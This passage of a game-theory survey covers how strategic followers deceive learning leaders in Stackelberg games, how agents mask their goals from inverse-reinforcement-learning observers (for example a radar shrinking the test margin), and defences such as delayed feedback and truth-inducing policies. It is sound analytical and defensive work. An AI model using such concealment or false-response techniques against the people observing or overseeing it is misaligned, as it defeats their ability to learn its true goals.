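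The calculation also assumes that the leader would have acted the same way whatever the system did. In the prisoner's dilemma from the tit-for-tat experiment, a follower who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets −1 a round. Defecting against the leader's logged moves would have earned it 0, so it has a swap regret of 1 per round even though it is playing well. A follower who always defects soon gets −2 a round but has no swap regret.

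If the log contains only the payoffs of the actions the system chose, the auditor needs the probability with which the system chose each one to estimate the payoffs of the other actions. These estimates can be very noisy, because a payoff from an action chosen with 1 percent probability gets a weight of 100. If the system has private information, the auditor may need profile swap regret, which is even harder to compute from a log.

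### What happens against a leader trained to exploit the system?

For this check, we train a leader against a copy of the system in a simulator, with the system's learning left on. Each training episode should cover the system's whole learning period, and training should credit the leader's early actions with the payoffs they bring later. If the trained leader averages clearly more per round than the Stackelberg value over a long horizon, the system has a weakness.

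If we don't know what a real leader would want, we can reward the trained leader with the system's swap regret. Mansour and colleagues' construction shows that some possible leader profits whenever swap regret is high, so this training searches over many motives at once.

If the trained leader fails, the training may be at fault. Planning against a learner can be computationally hard, and a leader may never discover the value of a threat that always works. Trying the same training against a system with a known weakness helps check for this problem. Against fictitious play in the Top-then-Bottom game, a leader should be able to earn about 0.9 a round. If the trained leader can't find a way to do that, its failure against the real system is weak evidence that the system is hard to exploit. Even a capable trained leader won't find attacks that the simulator leaves out, such as opening extra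 accounts.

### Inferring goals from an agent that knows it is being studied

Some systems try to infer what the observed agent wants as well as predict what it will do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says the method's key assumption is that this behaviour is optimal.

The boat's first 100 nights show how the assumption can fail. The boat earns −1 a night in the north when it could have earned 7 in the south. An observer who treats each patrol as the best choice for that night wrongly concludes that the north has the higher payoff. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to include the smuggler's learning in its model of the boat's problem and know how far ahead the boat plans.

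*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also stresses that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents it meets, so it proposes choosing interactions that reveal the parts of the reward that matter for later decisions. This can make learning more efficient, but an agent that knows about the experiment can use each interaction to mislead the experimenter.

Even honest behaviour leaves a lot of doubt about goals. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses a test from economics to check whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Suppose a shopper has £4 to spend. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys two pears. She could have bought two apples and had £2 left, so she must prefer the pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and she buys two apples, so by the same reasoning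 she must prefer the apples. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both days. When choices pass the test, many utility functions fit them, and Krishnamurthy argues for keeping all of these functions because a single best estimate isn't useful.

An agent that knows about the test can use it to hide what an observer is trying to learn. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a radar whose opponent sends it interference and watches its response to infer the budget that limits its transmissions. The radar's true budget satisfies the test's inequalities by some margin. The radar exceeds this budget by the smallest amounts that shrink the margin by a chosen fraction, so that the true budget seems to explain its behaviour poorly.

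Pattanayak and colleagues report that, in a simulation with 100 probes, small breaches masked the strategy well and more masking required larger breaches. However, they measure masking by the margin and don't report how wrong the opponent's estimate became. Their opponent also doesn't suspect anything.

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models the problem as a zero-sum game in which only one player knows the true objective, and the other infers what it can while allowing for concealment. A zero-sum model suits outright enemies better than agents whose interests partly overlap. An agent may not need a long record to deceive an observer. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) aims to mislead an observer who sees a single run of behaviour and considers a fixed set of possible reward functions.

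### When followers deceive a leader that learns

A leader may also learn, by trying out strategies and watching how followers respond. Suppose the boat doesn't know the smuggler's payoffs, so it tests several patrol schedules and commits to the one that seems best. If the smuggler responds honestly, the boat earns its Stackelberg value of 2 a night and he earns nothing.

The smuggler can instead act as if he loved the northern route. He runs north whenever the boat goes there on fewer than 85 percent of nights, and runs south otherwise.

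| Share of patrols going north | Smuggler's response | Boat's payoff | Smuggler's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Run north | −3 | 0 |
| 50% | Run north | −2 | −1 |
| 80% | Run north | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 85% | Run south | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 100% | Run south | −1 | 2 |

The best schedule the boat can find is 85 percent north. With this schedule, the boat earns 0.2 a night, less than the 1/3 it would earn without commitment. The smuggler loses money while the boat is testing, but then earns 1.1 a night for as long as the boat keeps to its schedule.

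*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls this imitative deception, because the follower always behaves exactly as some other type of follower would. In that paper, the follower chooses from a fixed list of types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets him invent any payoffs. It proves that he can then bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The boat's maximin value is only 1/7 a night. If the boat got just that, the smuggler would earn 8/7, or about 1.14, so the 85 percent plan is close to the best possible lie.

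The simplest way for a follower to bring about a chosen outcome is to respond to every other leader strategy in the way that is worst for the leader. A careful leader might notice that no set of payoffs could explain such responses. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can compute, in polynomial time, false payoffs that are just as effective. He can also adjust them to make the outcome he wants the leader's only optimal choice, while reducing his own payoff by as little as he likes.

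The follower doesn't have to know the leader's payoffs at the start. In Chen and colleagues' model, he reports false payoffs and sees which commitment the leader makes in response. For example, if the smuggler claims that he will always run south, the boat patrols the south every night, which reveals that it earns more by patrolling there when he runs south. He can work out his best lie from a number of such reports that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

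Chen and colleagues assume that the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower, which is plausible if accounts are easy to create. They also assume that the follower can ask whether a particular outcome is optimal for the leader, which avoids the difficulty of handling cases where several outcomes are optimal. They warn that this kind of deception will often be almost impossible for the leader to detect, because the follower acts consistently with the payoffs he reports.

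An audit of the leader's own log may not reveal that a follower is manipulating the leader. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) gives an example in which a leader uses a no-regret rule to choose between two actions. If the follower responded honestly, the leader would earn 0.3 from the first action and 0.2 from the second. Instead, the follower gives up 0.05 of its own payoff whenever the leader tries the first action, which cuts the leader's payoff from that action to 0.1. The leader therefore settles on the second action, and the follower earns 1 a round instead of 0.1. The log supports the leader's choice, since the first action earned the leader only 0.1 each time.

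Yu and Chen argue that a follower who sees only his own rewards can't manipulate the leader this way and should respond honestly. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that a leader shouldn't rely on honest responses if followers can experiment and watch how the leader reacts.

### Delaying the use of feedback

A follower lies because he expects the leader to act on the lie. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, make lying less attractive by having the leader wait D rounds before it uses any response. Suppose the follower values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, with payoffs between 0 and 1. A lie can then bring him at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ in later rounds, so he won't give up more than that now. To keep this below ε, the leader can set

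$$D=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rceil.$$

For ε = 0.1, the delay is 47 rounds if γ is 0.9, 691 if it is 0.99, and 9,211 if it is 0.999.

The smuggler's payoffs cover a range of 6 points, so with an ε of 0.1 he might still give up as much as 0.6 points on a single night. If the boat goes north half the time, he would get 1 point less by running north than by staying in port, so he stays in port. If it goes north 40 percent of the time, he would lose only 0.4 points by running north, and the delay may not prevent that lie. The boat therefore still needs a margin, and must tolerate false responses near the boundaries when it learns.

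The main price is slower learning. A leader can add a delay to any learning algorithm by running D copies in turn, but this can multiply its regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues get better results by collecting responses in batches. For security games with n targets, they limit the leader's total regret to roughly

$$n\left(\log T+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A more patient follower then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the leader doesn't know how patient he is, the bound grows by another factor of about log T.

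In simulations with 100 targets, randomly drawn payoffs and honest attackers, Haghtalab and colleagues also found that their algorithm, Clinch, needed fewer than 2,000 responses, compared with more than two million for the previous best method. A delay has another drawback if followers' goals really change, because the leader is just as slow to respond to an honest change.

Delay doesn't work if the follower cares about the future as much as the present. Suppose a buyer values an item at either £1 or £3, with equal odds, and wants one in each of two rounds. A fixed price of £3 earns the seller £3 on average. Starting at £3 and dropping to £1 only if the buyer refuses would earn £3.50 on average if the buyer accepted any price up to their value. But a buyer with the higher value does better by refusing once and then paying £1, so the seller earns only £1.

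Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call the general result the No Learning Theorem. If the buyer is patient and his value never changes, no pricing plan beats offering the best single-round price every time. They also show that pricing is unusual. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. The best plan is NP-hard to find, but a simpler one that learns for a few rounds and then uses what it learned did well in their simulations. The leader must be able to commit to its plan in advance. Otherwise, followers may hold back for fear of how it will use the information, like workers who keep their output low to avoid higher targets.

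### Policies that anticipate false reports

A leader can also choose its strategies so that followers have no reason to lie. In Gan and colleagues' example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and faces one of two equally likely types of poacher. Type A earns 3 from an unguarded area 1, while type B earns 1. If the ranger knows the type, she does best by guarding area 1 three quarters of the time against type A, which earns her 0.5, and half the time against type B, which earns her 0. But type A earns 0 by being honest and 1 by imitating type B. If he imitates type B, the ranger earns 0 against both types.

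The ranger can fix this by guarding area 1 just over half the time against type B, who then attacks area 2. This lowers her payoff against him by only about 0.005. A type A poacher who wants to pass as type B must now also attack area 2, where he would lose 1/3, so he prefers to behave as type A. The ranger earns 0.2475 on average, while the best single schedule for both types earns her 0. But the fix works only if the impostor has to keep behaving like type B. If he could pass as type B while the ranger was learning and then attack area 1 once, he would still earn about 1 from that attack.

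Finding even a roughly optimal policy of this kind is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomise over strategies for each reported type and only considers policies that make honest reporting every follower's best choice.

A leader sometimes benefits from letting a follower lie. In a prisoner's dilemma where the leader commits first, the leader normally defects, because an honest follower would defect whatever the leader did. If the follower pretends to prefer cooperating when the leader cooperates, and acts accordingly, the leader can safely cooperate, and both get −1 instead of −2.

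### When manipulation is limited

Sometimes a follower can afford only a limited amount of manipulation. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader who estimates a follower's private type from noisy observations of his actions and uses the estimate to set his incentives. The follower's budget, $C_T$, limits the expected sum of his squared deviations from the honest response over T rounds. The smallest worst-case regret the leader can guarantee is of order

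$$\max\{\log T,\ \min(C_T,T)\}.$$

The log T term is the loss from learning from noisy data, which occurs even without manipulation. If the follower's total budget stays fixed as T grows, manipulation doesn't change the rate. If the follower can manipulate by a constant amount each round, the leader's average loss doesn't shrink to zero.

No learning policy can improve on this rate, because a leader that could tell similar types apart very accurately would give one of them a reason to imitate the other. A simple policy achieves the rate by correcting all past observations for the effect of the leader's own estimates and then averaging them. The policy doesn't need to know the follower's budget. The result covers only one family of games with quadratic costs, and it omits constants that could matter a lot in practice.

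Güçlü and colleagues also give an example where manipulation helps the leader. The follower's type is either 1 or −1, and the leader estimates it with a crude rule that uses only the latest observation. When the true type is 1, this rule gives an average estimate of about 0.46. The follower wants the estimate to be 3, so he pushes it upwards, and with a budget of 0.0003 per round he raises it to about 0.48. This brings it closer to the truth and lowers the leader's regret. With a budget of 0.01 per round, the direct harm from his deviations outweighs the benefit, and the leader is worse off than with no manipulation.

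By the paper's formula, even the most helpful budget lowers the leader's regret by only about 0.3 percent, from 0.1461 to 0.1457 per round. The leader could do far better by replacing the crude rule with the averaging policy, whose regret per round shrinks to zero when there is no manipulation.
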